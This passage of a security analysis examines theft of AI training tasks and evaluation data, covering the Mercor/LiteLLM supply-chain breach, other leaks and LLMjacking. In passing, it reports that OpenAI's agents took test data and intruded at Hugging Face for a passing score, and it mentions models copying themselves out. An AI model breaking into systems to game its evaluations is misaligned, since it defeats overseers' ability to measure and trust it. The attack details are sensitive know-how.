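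The European code's model of an outside attacker without state backing is equivalent to about ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. By the earlier estimate, stealing a new set of 2,000 office tasks would save a rival about $2.5 million. An operation of that size against a supplier could therefore pay for itself with one set, if it succeeded and the rival escaped legal consequences.

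Departing employees don't have to break in, and they know which tasks the developer kept. A file of instructions and rubrics fits on any phone. Most of them would want a head start in their next job, where they can use both the files and what they remember about training methods. A departing contractor usually has less to take but may be tempted to sell the same work twice. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and some of the cases described later involve insiders.

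Even commitments to protect weights have left out the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard intended to prevent the theft of model weights. The month it was published, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

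State intelligence services have the widest choice of methods. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and getting a recruit hired by the target company. Getting a recruit hired would be easy at a supplier that takes on many contractors quickly. RAND warned against judging such an attack by its full cost, because a state that has already built the tools can reuse them cheaply. A state service would probably pass stolen environments to companies in its own country, but it might keep the safety rulings, attack lists and dangerous answer keys for itself.

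The European code also counts an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's systems as an insider threat. In July, OpenAI's agents took test data without copying themselves.

### When a thief would prefer the weights

The main objection to worrying about data theft is that a thief who could take either the data or the weights would choose the weights. RAND makes a strong case for this. To use the model, a thief with the weights needs only computers and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights might reveal. The thief could also have the stolen model write new tasks, solve them and grade the answers, as distillers do, but without an account that someone could close.

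The comparison depends on the thief's chances as well as the value of the files. Leaving costs aside, data is the better target if

*p*(data) × *V*(data) > *p*(weights) × *V*(weights),

where *p* is the chance of success and *V* is the value to the thief. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion and the task set $2.5 million, and the thief has a 20 per cent chance of taking the tasks. The attempt on the tasks is then worth $500,000 on average. An attempt on the weights is worth more as soon as its chance of success exceeds one in 2,000.

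This supports the objection for a state service, which may well have better odds than that. A criminal group or a single contractor may have no realistic chance. An attack on weights also costs more and carries heavier penalties, which are further reasons not to try.

Some thieves would prefer data even if they could also take the model weights. If a developer offered customers a stolen model, the owner could recognise it by its behaviour. A developer that trained its own model on stolen tasks would leave much fainter evidence.

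A rival may also have a good model that lacks one skill, such as tax law. It can't copy that skill from a competitor's weights into its own model, but it can train on the competitor's tax tasks, just as training on Mercor's tasks improved models from Alibaba and Z.ai. Companies such as Alibaba release their weights for free, so a small developer can download a capable base model and may lack only good tasks.

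Someone who wants to cheat on a test or get around a safety rule needs the answer key or the instructions, and the weights don't contain these in readable form. An attacker with private access to the weights could search for weak points unobserved, but reading the answer key or instructions is quicker.

Stolen weights also fall behind as the owner keeps training its model. A thief who wants to keep up needs environments to train the stolen model further, so a state intelligence service that had already taken the weights would still have a reason to steal from the environments' supplier.

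## The breach at Mercor in 2026

Intruders got into Mercor in March 2026 through an attack on thousands of companies at once. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Mercor has confirmed that an intruder downloaded data, including contractors' personal information. Most public information about the rest of the stolen data comes from Lapsus$, the extortion group that offered it for sale, or from small samples that reporters saw.

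### How the attackers got in

TeamPCP became known in late 2025 for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software the victims trust. According to *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), its members hide malware in tools that programmers use, steal the passwords of people who install them, and use those passwords to tamper with more tools. In March 2026 they tampered with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates this to 19 March.

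LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically while preparing new versions of their tool. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses that made this dangerous. LiteLLM didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one. Every step of its build process shared one environment. That environment also held long-lasting credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the malicious scanner could read.

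The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python packages. They did not change LiteLLM's source code, so anyone who inspected it would have seen nothing wrong. The malicious versions searched each computer for passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to the attackers. NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to the English health service, warned that the code could run whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. Some companies may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

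The first malicious version went online at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. NHS Digital reports that PyPI blocked them at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00, by which time its team had got the files deleted.

The difference matters because the tool is so widely used. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports 97 million downloads a month, or about 135,000 an hour. At that rate, there would be about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 400,000 in three hours, although many users were safe because they had pinned an older version. Krebs reports that the security company CloudSEK found the attack had collected keys and other secrets from more than 2,500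 organisations.

Several accounts, including The Next Web's and SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, date the LiteLLM attack to 27 March. According to Datadog Security Labs, the attackers published malicious versions of a different package, telnyx, on that day, which probably explains the confusion. Mercor's own dates also fit an attack on 24 March.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to contractors on 25 June, says the malware let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March. Mercor called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy instead, and didn't explain which stolen keys the intruder had used. LiteLLM had advised affected users to replace every key on their systems. Until a company does so, an intruder can keep getting in with stolen keys, even after the company deletes the malware.

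### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Lapsus$ announced on 30 March that it had Mercor's data. Mercor then confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, called this the first official admission by a victim of the campaign.

It isn't certain who broke in. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that it wasn't clear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and cited researchers at the security company Wiz who thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026), a June analysis by the security company Flare, says that TeamPCP sells stolen data through Lapsus$. A Google analyst told Krebs that TeamPCP was a "peer community" of skilled individuals without a single operator.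 If several members had access to Mercor's files, several may have kept copies, regardless of who handled the sale.

Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. According to The Next Web, which relied on court filings and the hackers' own claims, this consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the group's website claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes". The Next Web also wrote that Mercor had found that the breach exposed four terabytes, but Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* says that Mercor had confirmed neither the size nor the authenticity of the leak.

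Reporters saw much less. TechCrunch reviewed the samples that Lapsus$ had published. According to Nolan's summary of its report, they included what appeared to be Slack messages and records from an internal ticketing system, along with two videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

| Material | Mercor | Lapsus$ | Reporters and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' personal information | Confirmed that an intruder downloaded it | 211 GB user database | Lawsuits allege that the breach exposed over 40,000 people |
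| Interviews and identity documents | Had not confirmed the claim | About 3,000 GB | TechCrunch saw two videos of contractors with AI systems |
| Source code | Had not confirmed the claim | 939 GB | TechCrunch's reported sample included none |
| Slack messages and tickets | Had not confirmed the claim | Published samples | TechCrunch saw what appeared to be both |
| Client datasets, instructions and grading settings | Did not comment on the reports | Not listed separately | Unconfirmed reports; Wired reported that AI developers were worried |

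The evidence is therefore weakest for the material that matters most to a rival. Interview recordings might help someone build an AI recruiter, and plaintiffs in at least one lawsuit allege that Mercor itself trained models on them. But a developer that wanted to make its model better at tax work would need the tasks and rubrics, which Lapsus$ is not known to have listed.

They could still be in the stolen data. At 40 bytes a line, 939 gigabytes would be more than 20 billion lines of code, far more than a company with about 400 employees could write. If the figure is accurate, the source code folder must also hold a lot of other material, perhaps datasets or the container images in which Mercor ships its simulated companies. This is only a guess based on the folder's size, which Lapsus$ may have exaggerated.

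Client material could also have leaked through records of workers' activity. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the lawsuits allege the breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers. These could show client material such as a rubric that a lawyer was writing. Slack messages may contain project instructions, complaints about a grader or the name of an unreleased product. A rival could use a language model to find these details cheaply among the many ordinary messages.

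The Next Web, drawing on Wired, reported that the breach might have exposed how Mercor's customers select data, their labelling rules and their training strategies. Some of this would be secret methods rather than data. Nolan described reports about customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed.

Copying the roughly 4,150 gigabytes claimed in seven days would require an average of nearly 600 gigabytes a day. An upload limit of 100 gigabytes a day would have extended the copying to about six weeks. But the 40-gigabyte set of office tasks and applications described in the previous section would have taken only about 10 hours to copy under that limit, so Mercor could have stopped most of the theft and still lost a set of that size.

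### What the asking price can establish

Kannegieter reports that the sellers allegedly offered a non-exclusive copy for $1 million. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the price equaled about 16 hours of their pay, or about six hours by the summer, when Mercor was paying out more than $4 million a day. Kannegieter argues that if the stolen data covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects, the contractors' pay alone could be many times the price.

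The comparison does show that a buyer could come out ahead with little usable work. If the copy contained two days' worth of finished tasks that suited the buyer's model, the buyer would have paid a third of what Mercor paid people to make them. Even one such sale undercuts the prices of a supplier whose customers pay for new work.

But it can't show that the copy contained any finished tasks. Wired wrote that it was unclear whether the data would help a competitor, and Kannegieter says nobody outside knows how much annotated data the copy included. Contractors' pay also covers work with little resale value, such as judging the answers of one customer's unreleased model or writing tasks that fail testing.

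An asking price is also only the seller's opening offer. A thief who can sell the same files many times may ask for less than they cost to make. Buyers can't inspect all the files first or sue if they turn out to be worthless, which lowers the price further. An extortion group may advertise a sale mainly to frighten its victim into paying. A low price therefore doesn't show whether the files are valuable.

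The earlier cost estimate gives a better idea of what a cautious buyer should pay. Stealing a new set of 2,000 office tasks would save a rival about $2.5 million after it had adapted them. If *p* is the chance that the copy contains such a set, and the rest of it is useless to the buyer, the expected gain is

gain = *p* × $2.5 million − $1 million.

The buyer would break even at *p* = 40 per cent, ignoring the risk of a lawsuit. For $1 million, a developer could lawfully buy about 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, and the supplier would fix the broken ones. A developer that could buy from Mercor or its competitors had little reason to risk buying the stolen copy, unless it wanted other customers' instructions and grading settings, which no supplier could properly sell.

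### How the customers reacted

Wired reported in early April that Meta had stopped all its work with Mercor indefinitely. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS, and said the company was investigating. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*, a French account of Wired's report, says that contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log their hours and that Mercor didn't tell them why. One of the projects, Chordus, taught Meta's models to check their answers against several web sources.

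OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Reports about Anthropic are inconsistent. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says OpenAI and Anthropic were both reviewing whether the breach had exposed their training data. The Next Web mentions an investigation at Anthropic in its summary but later says the company hadn't commented publicly. It also says Google was understood to be assessing the breach. None of the four developers is known to have published what it found.

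Meta may have reacted more strongly because Mercor held more of its sensitive material, or because Meta could leave more easily. Meta part-owns Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had moved their business away from Scale AI, so they had fewer other suppliers to turn to.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers in July. By then Mercor was telling investors that it could raise money at $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025, and it had just bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up in which Mercor's chief executive had invested. By November it had reached that valuation, and its gross annualised revenue had tripled from the $1 billion at which Kannegieter put it around the time of the breach.

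This growth is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the breach did the customers limited harm, because they could ask Mercor what it had lost and they kept buying. A developer whose labelling rules had been stolen couldn't undo the theft by changing supplier, and it still needed new tasks for its next model. The customers therefore had more reason to demand better security than to leave.

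### The lawsuits

Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action in a federal court in California on 1 April, the day after Mercor confirmed the breach. According to The Next Web, she alleges that Mercor's poor security and its reliance on LiteLLM without enough monitoring exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. Contractors had filed five suits by mid-April, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which cites Business Insider. The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven class actions by 23 April.

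These suits mostly concern the people whose data was in the files. Besides the screenshots, they mention interview recordings and facial biometric data, which victims can't replace as they could a password. Mercor offered affected contractors two years of free credit monitoring, which would help detect a fraudulent loan but not a deepfake built from an interview.

PYMNTS reports an allegation that Mercor trained its customers' models on material that other companies may own. If this is true, some of the files stolen from Mercor had already been taken from somebody else, as in the earlier example of a contractor who uploads a former employer's financial model. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and complied with all relevant laws.

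The lawsuits could reveal more than the press has. To decide whether Mercor's security was adequate, a court may need to know which systems the intruder reached and how long the copying took. But the plaintiffs have little reason to ask about OpenAI's rubrics, and Mercor's customers would want those details kept out of public filings.

### Whether anyone bought or used the data

Kannegieter predicted in April that developers trying to catch up, especially in China, would seek the stolen data. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly named a buyer or shown that a developer had trained a model on the data. That is weak evidence that no sale took place, because buyer and seller would both want to hide a sale. A developer could also have read the instructions and adopted the useful rules without training on any of the files.

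Police may now have better evidence. 24tv.ua's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by Ars Technica, says that a Google analyst spent months under a false identity winning the trust of a hacker, who was then invited to join TeamPCP. This got the analyst into a private chat with about 12 of the group's main members. The analyst found a server full of stolen logins, and Google sent cloud companies hundreds of warnings so they could cancel the credentials. In April, a rival group that had quarrelled with TeamPCP over money gave the police its chat logs.

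On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the police called them "principal participants" in the group and seized electronic devices. The devices might show who received Mercor's files, but the records could be elsewhere if Lapsus$ handled the sale on its own.

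Mercor has Chinese customers, which makes a theft harder to prove. Its chief executive has confirmed this and says they bring in less than 1 per cent of revenue, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian account of a Forbes report. If one of those customers' models showed signs of having been trained on a Mercor task, the developer could say that it had bought the task.

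## Other reported leaks and thefts at AI firms and their suppliers

Confidential material has leaked from other AI companies and their suppliers through public web links, copying by an employee, and stolen passwords. Some of it was training data or the accompanying instructions. But in most of the break-ins, the thieves seem to have wanted money, logins or personal records, and any datasets they took were incidental.

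### Documents that anyone with the link could open

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI was using public Google Docs to run projects for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents contained internal instructions, training data and other project material, and at least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's work. Anyone with a link could open the documents and edit some of them.

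A public link helps a supplier take on contractors quickly, because nobody has to set up an account for each new worker. But the link keeps working for people who have left the project and for anyone they forward it to, and the supplier can't easily tell who has read the file. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky". An outsider could also have poisoned the data by editing a rule that contractors used to grade a model's answers, though there are no reports that anyone did.

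A month later, the magazine Inc. found that Surge AI had left its safety guidelines for contractors in a public Google document. According to Inc.'s article, *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), the guidelines covered medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, among other subjects. Futurism says that Surge hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. Surge had last updated the document in July 2024, so some of the rules may have been out of date when Inc. found it, though an attacker could have checked by trying them on a current model.

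Business Insider also found a spreadsheet, reportedly made by Surge, of websites that contractors should use or avoid when helping to train Claude. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until the reporters flagged it, according to the Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. A rival could draw up a similar list in a few days, so this was a much smaller loss than the safety guidelines or Google's manuals.

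Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left internal material, including details of an unreleased model, in an unsecured data store. Fortune compared this with Apple's redesigned App Store site, which went online in late 2025 with debugging files that let anyone with a browser read its code.

All of these cases are exposures, because nobody has shown that a rival copied the files. They are still among the clearest public evidence that such material leaks, since reporters read the documents themselves instead of relying on a hacker's description.

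### An engineer's copies of Google's files

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. A US court convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets. According to *What the Google AI theft case reveals about Chinese talent plans* (2026), by DTEX, a company that specialises in insider threats, he pasted the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. A system that checked only for copies of the original files would probably have missed them.

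The files covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that coordinates thousands of chips during training. While he worked at Google, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company. He later founded another, whose internal plans proposed to "replicate and upgrade" computing platforms like Google's. When Google began investigating in December 2023, he signed a statement about deleting company files but did not mention the uploads in it.

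Ding took knowledge of how to run large training jobs, not training data. This was still capability theft, because it could have saved a new company years of engineering. Prosecutors had the files, the upload dates and a business plan that showed what he wanted them for, which made the case easier to prove than many data thefts would be. For example, a contractor who rewrites a rubric from memory leaves none of that evidence.

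Among data suppliers, public reports about departing staff mostly concern recruitment. In February 2026, Mercor was offering signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million to employees of its rival micro1, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). Recruiting a competitor's staff is lawful, and Forbes doesn't suggest that anyone took files. The largest bonus is close to the $2.5 million that a rival might save by stealing a new set of 2,000 tasks. An experienced employee could be worth as much as the tasks, because they know how to make more and which kinds customers send back.

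### When a supplier gets a new owner

A developer can also lose control of its secrets when a competitor buys a stake in the company that holds them. According to *Scale AI used public Google Docs for confidential work with Meta, xAI* (2025), Meta agreed to pay $14.8 billion for a stake in Scale AI in June 2025 and hired the supplier's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Reuters soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

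According to *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, which relays the Reuters report, rival laboratories worried that their strategy and technical work would leak. A supplier like Scale learns what its customers' models get wrong, what they plan to test and sometimes how an unreleased model behaves. Before the deal, Scale would have hurt its own business by passing any of this to Meta, but afterwards Meta owned nearly half of that business.

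Nobody has shown that Scale gave Meta another customer's files, and Meta's purchase of a stake didn't release Scale from its confidentiality agreements. But Google couldn't check whether its files had been shared. Wang also left with whatever he knew about his former customers' projects, as any departing employee would. Leaving Scale protected only Google's future orders, because Scale had already seen the earlier ones.

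Less than two weeks after Reuters' report, Business Insider described the open documents. Anyone with the link to one of Google's manuals, at Meta or any other company, could have read it without Scale's help. Google had reason to worry about Scale's new owner, but Scale's everyday security was already a bigger problem.

### Break-ins

#### OpenAI's staff forum

In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The company told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* describes the hacker as a private individual who gained access to internal secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, called it a "major security incident". Unnamed company sources told the Times that the hacker had reached only the forum, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI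 breach is a reminder that AI companies are treasure troves* (2024).

Both descriptions can be true. A forum doesn't usually hold datasets, but researchers who discuss their work there may reveal secrets about their methods, such as which experiments failed. OpenAI has not published an account of what the hacker read, so outsiders can't judge how much a rival would have learned.

#### TELUS Digital

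TELUS Digital, part of the Canadian telecoms company Telus, provides customer support, content moderation and AI data services to other companies, according to teiss' *TELUS Digital investigates cybersecurity breach as threat actors claim massive data theft*. On 12 March 2026, it confirmed that an intruder had got into some of its systems. An extortion group called ShinyHunters said it had taken between 700 terabytes and one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of data, a figure that Telus had not confirmed when ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Claims Theft of Up to 1 Petabyte of Data from Telus* (2026) appeared. The group used stolen Google Cloud credentials and tried to extort $65 million, according to TechRadar's *Telus Digital confirms breach*.

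TELUS Digital said the intrusion affected a limited number of systems, and it brought in police and outside investigators, according to *Telus Digital data breach confirmed after ShinyHunters claims 1PB theft* (Constantinescu, 2026). Stealing as much data as the hackers claim would take a long time or a very fast connection. A connection running at one gigabit per second moves about 10.8 terabytes a day, so copying 700 terabytes would take about 65 days. A theft of that size is possible, because copying from one cloud account to another can go much faster, and Hackread's *ShinyHunters Claims 1 Petabyte Data Breach at Telus Digital* says the hackers had reportedly been inside for quite some time.

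Hackread lists the claimed files as code, employee records and recordings of support calls. Press accounts of the claim don't mention training data, even though the company works with it. A 40-gigabyte task set, like the one in the earlier example, would be less than one part in 17,000 of the smaller total, so its absence from a hacker's short summary is only weak evidence that no such data was taken.

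#### Fireworks AI

The breach at Fireworks AI is the case in which criminals most clearly reached AI datasets. The company runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was using its internal credentials to read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts and often include passwords and keys. The variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which may need a key to call another company's model as a judge. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

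On 24 October, the attacker reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them and had been breached the day before. On 9 November, Fireworks announced that the attacker had reached billing information and, for a limited number of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (dates from David (2026), *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks had hired the security company Palo Alto Networks to investigate, and it blamed a known criminal group with financial motives (Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the second intrusion reached tens of thousands of files.

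Fireworks has not said publicly what the datasets contained. Three customers' accounts give some idea of the variety:

- Uber lost personal records, including the driving licence numbers of nearly 150,000 drivers, according to Inc. Russia. The attacker read them from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts didn't go off.
- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of customers' chats with its AI assistant. They came from fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces, and most had nothing to link them to a customer (Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*).
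- Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lost records of its coding agent's sessions, mostly from 2025.

Cursor's records were the closest to training data. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, they came from users who had not turned on privacy mode, so Cursor was free to train on them. Such a record can include a programmer's request and what the agent did in response, much like a rollout log. A rival could fine-tune a model on the successful sessions.

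The attacker is only known to have used the records to find credentials. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, a key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a storage area containing the records. Some still contained users' or staff credentials, which let the attacker into other software that Cursor used. There, the attacker found another credential and used it on 29 October to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 developers (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

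The companies revised their statements as the investigations went on. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to datasets, then confirmed such access about a month later, although some of it may have happened after the first statement. Notion at first believed it had lost only synthetic test data, but confirmed six days later that the attackers had real conversations, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. A supplier's first assurance that nobody accessed the training data is therefore weak evidence.

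#### Stolen keys and distillation

Fireworks was one of at least 14 AI developer platforms that reported incidents between October and early November 2026. Read and McCarthy (2026) compiled the list in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* for the security company Wiz, which found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group. In several cases, the thieves were looking for API keys, which let a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense. Using or reselling this stolen access is called LLMjacking.

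Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz traced two stolen keys, each of which someone tested within 30 minutes of the theft. Four days later, someone used the first key to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, about 90 per cent of which succeeded. The second key was used to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, of which more than a million succeeded. At list prices, the calls made with the two keys cost the owners more than $100,000.

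The criminals who broke into these platforms probably targeted the keys because thieves can sell a working key within days to anyone who wants cheap access to a model, while only an AI developer has much use for a stolen set of tasks.

Stolen keys can still lead to capability theft, because distillation requires many answers from a strong model. More than 1.7 million calls succeeded with the two keys, over ten times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Wiz thought the second key had probably reached a group that resells access, so the calls may have come from many ordinary users.

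On 16 October, an attacker got into the system that the coding tool OpenCode uses to manage users' keys, and some users later found charges of more than $1,000. OpenCode called this a large-scale distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). It hasn't published evidence for this, and the charges alone would look the same if the attacker had sold the keys. If OpenCode is right, this is the clearest public case of a developer benefiting from criminals' methods.

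Suppliers can hold valuable keys even if they hold no training data. Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, told customers in 2026 to replace the keys they had stored with it. The security specialist Jaime Blasco told SecurityWeek that every such tool becomes "a credential warehouse". In November 2025, an intruder took a dataset of developers' names, email addresses and other account details from OpenAI's supplier Mixpanel, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties*. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

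### What the takers wanted

The table includes the Mercor breach and the intrusion at Hugging Face for comparison. The last column is partly inference, because thieves rarely explain their actions.

| Case | Training or evaluation material that got out | What the taker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI documents, 2025 | Instructions and training data | No known taker |
| Surge AI documents, 2025 | Safety guidelines, list of websites | No known taker |
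| Anthropic data store, 2026 | None reported | No known taker |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | None; chip designs and training software | To build a similar computing platform |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | None reported | Unknown |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | None | Unknown |
| TELUS Digital, 2026 | None reported | Ransom |
| Mercor, 2026 | Unconfirmed | Ransom or a sale |
| Braintrust, 2026 | None reported | Probably keys |
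| Hugging Face, 2026 | Private test data and records | A passing score |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Datasets, agents' session records | Access to models |
| OpenCode, 2026 | None reported | Access to models, perhaps for distillation |

Eight of the twelve incidents were break-ins. Intruders are known to have reached AI datasets or test material in two of the eight, at Fireworks and Hugging Face. Only the Hugging Face intruders, which were OpenAI's agents, were looking for such material. Adding the other 12 platforms on Wiz's list would make the proportion even smaller.

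Nobody in these cases is known to have broken into a company to get its training data. The open documents mostly contained the instructions a rival would want, and a rival could have obtained them without breaking in.

### Which thefts become public

These cases are a biased sample of the leaks and thefts that have happened. In the United States, state laws require companies to notify people whose personal information has been stolen. Uber therefore filed notices with several attorneys general, and the press could report how many drivers were affected. A company that loses only its rubrics usually has no such duty and has good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's forum breach became public only because people told a newspaper about it.

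The thief's motive also affects whether a theft becomes public. An extortion group has to announce a theft to put pressure on the victim, while a rival or an intelligence service gains by hiding it. The victim may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy. Google began investigating Ding seven months after the period in which he made the 1,000 uploads.

Suppose that *n* intruders have stolen training data and that each theft has a chance *d* of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that none has become public is

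(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If half of such thefts became public, 13 thefts would almost certainly have produced at least one public case. If only 5 per cent did, there would be about an even chance that none of the 13 became public (0.95¹³ ≈ 51 per cent). The absence of public cases is therefore good evidence against frequent theft only if such thefts are hard to hide. The table also includes no Chinese developers or data suppliers, but that doesn't prove that thieves haven't targeted them.

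Public reports can also overstate the size of a theft, because extortion groups have an incentive to exaggerate. The largest figures, such as ShinyHunters' claim of a petabyte, are therefore among the least reliable.

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at a leading laboratory who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's work. The story came second-hand from an insider. The reasoning is faulty because stolen tasks can improve one skill without making the whole model resemble the victim's. Edouard Harris of Gladstone said that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but did not name a case that outsiders could check.

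## Lawful sales to rival labs and the case for protecting the data

A Chinese developer that wants tasks written by American experts can usually buy them from the suppliers that serve OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the strongest objection to worrying about theft, because a company gains little by stealing tasks it can afford to buy.

### What Forbes and ChinaTalk found

On 5 August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes, the figure came from two entrepreneurs who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate figure for reinforcement learning environments.

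Forbes named Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as suppliers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers. According to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, the Bosnian edition's account of the investigation, some contracts were for "off-the-shelf" datasets, which a supplier can sell to many customers. A data consultant told Forbes that much of the data behind American models' progress also ends up in Chinese laboratories.

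The sums reported for individual suppliers add up to much less than $500 million. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and Mercor got about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from them, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Mercor's revenue was then running at about $2 billion a year, which puts its Chinese business at roughly $40 million a year. Unless the $500 million estimate is too high, the other $410 million or so must have gone to Surge, Turing and smaller firms, whose Chinese revenue isn't public. Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose their customers, but none of the three denied selling to Chinese laboratories.

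ChinaTalk's investigation followed on 11 November and named nine companies. The evidence differs a good deal between them:

| Supplier | Reported Chinese business | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Software engineering environments for Alibaba | Data that ChinaTalk saw; an unnamed source at a Chinese laboratory |
| Surge AI | Environments for Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai | Reports by Forbes and SemiAnalysis; ChinaTalk found only possible signs of Tencent |
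| AfterQuery | About half of $100 million in annual revenue | Press report |
| Turing | Work for Chinese laboratories | Named by both investigations |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Work for Chinese laboratories | Named by ChinaTalk; the work and the evidence vary |

The evidence on Mercor is the most specific. Forbes had seen messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee was arranging purchases from the company, but couldn't say what Alibaba was buying. ChinaTalk's data showed what the purchases were. A company on the list didn't necessarily sell environments, and neither investigation measured how much the purchases improved a Chinese model.

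Mercor evidently expects more of this business. It plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to two people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### The dispute of December 2026

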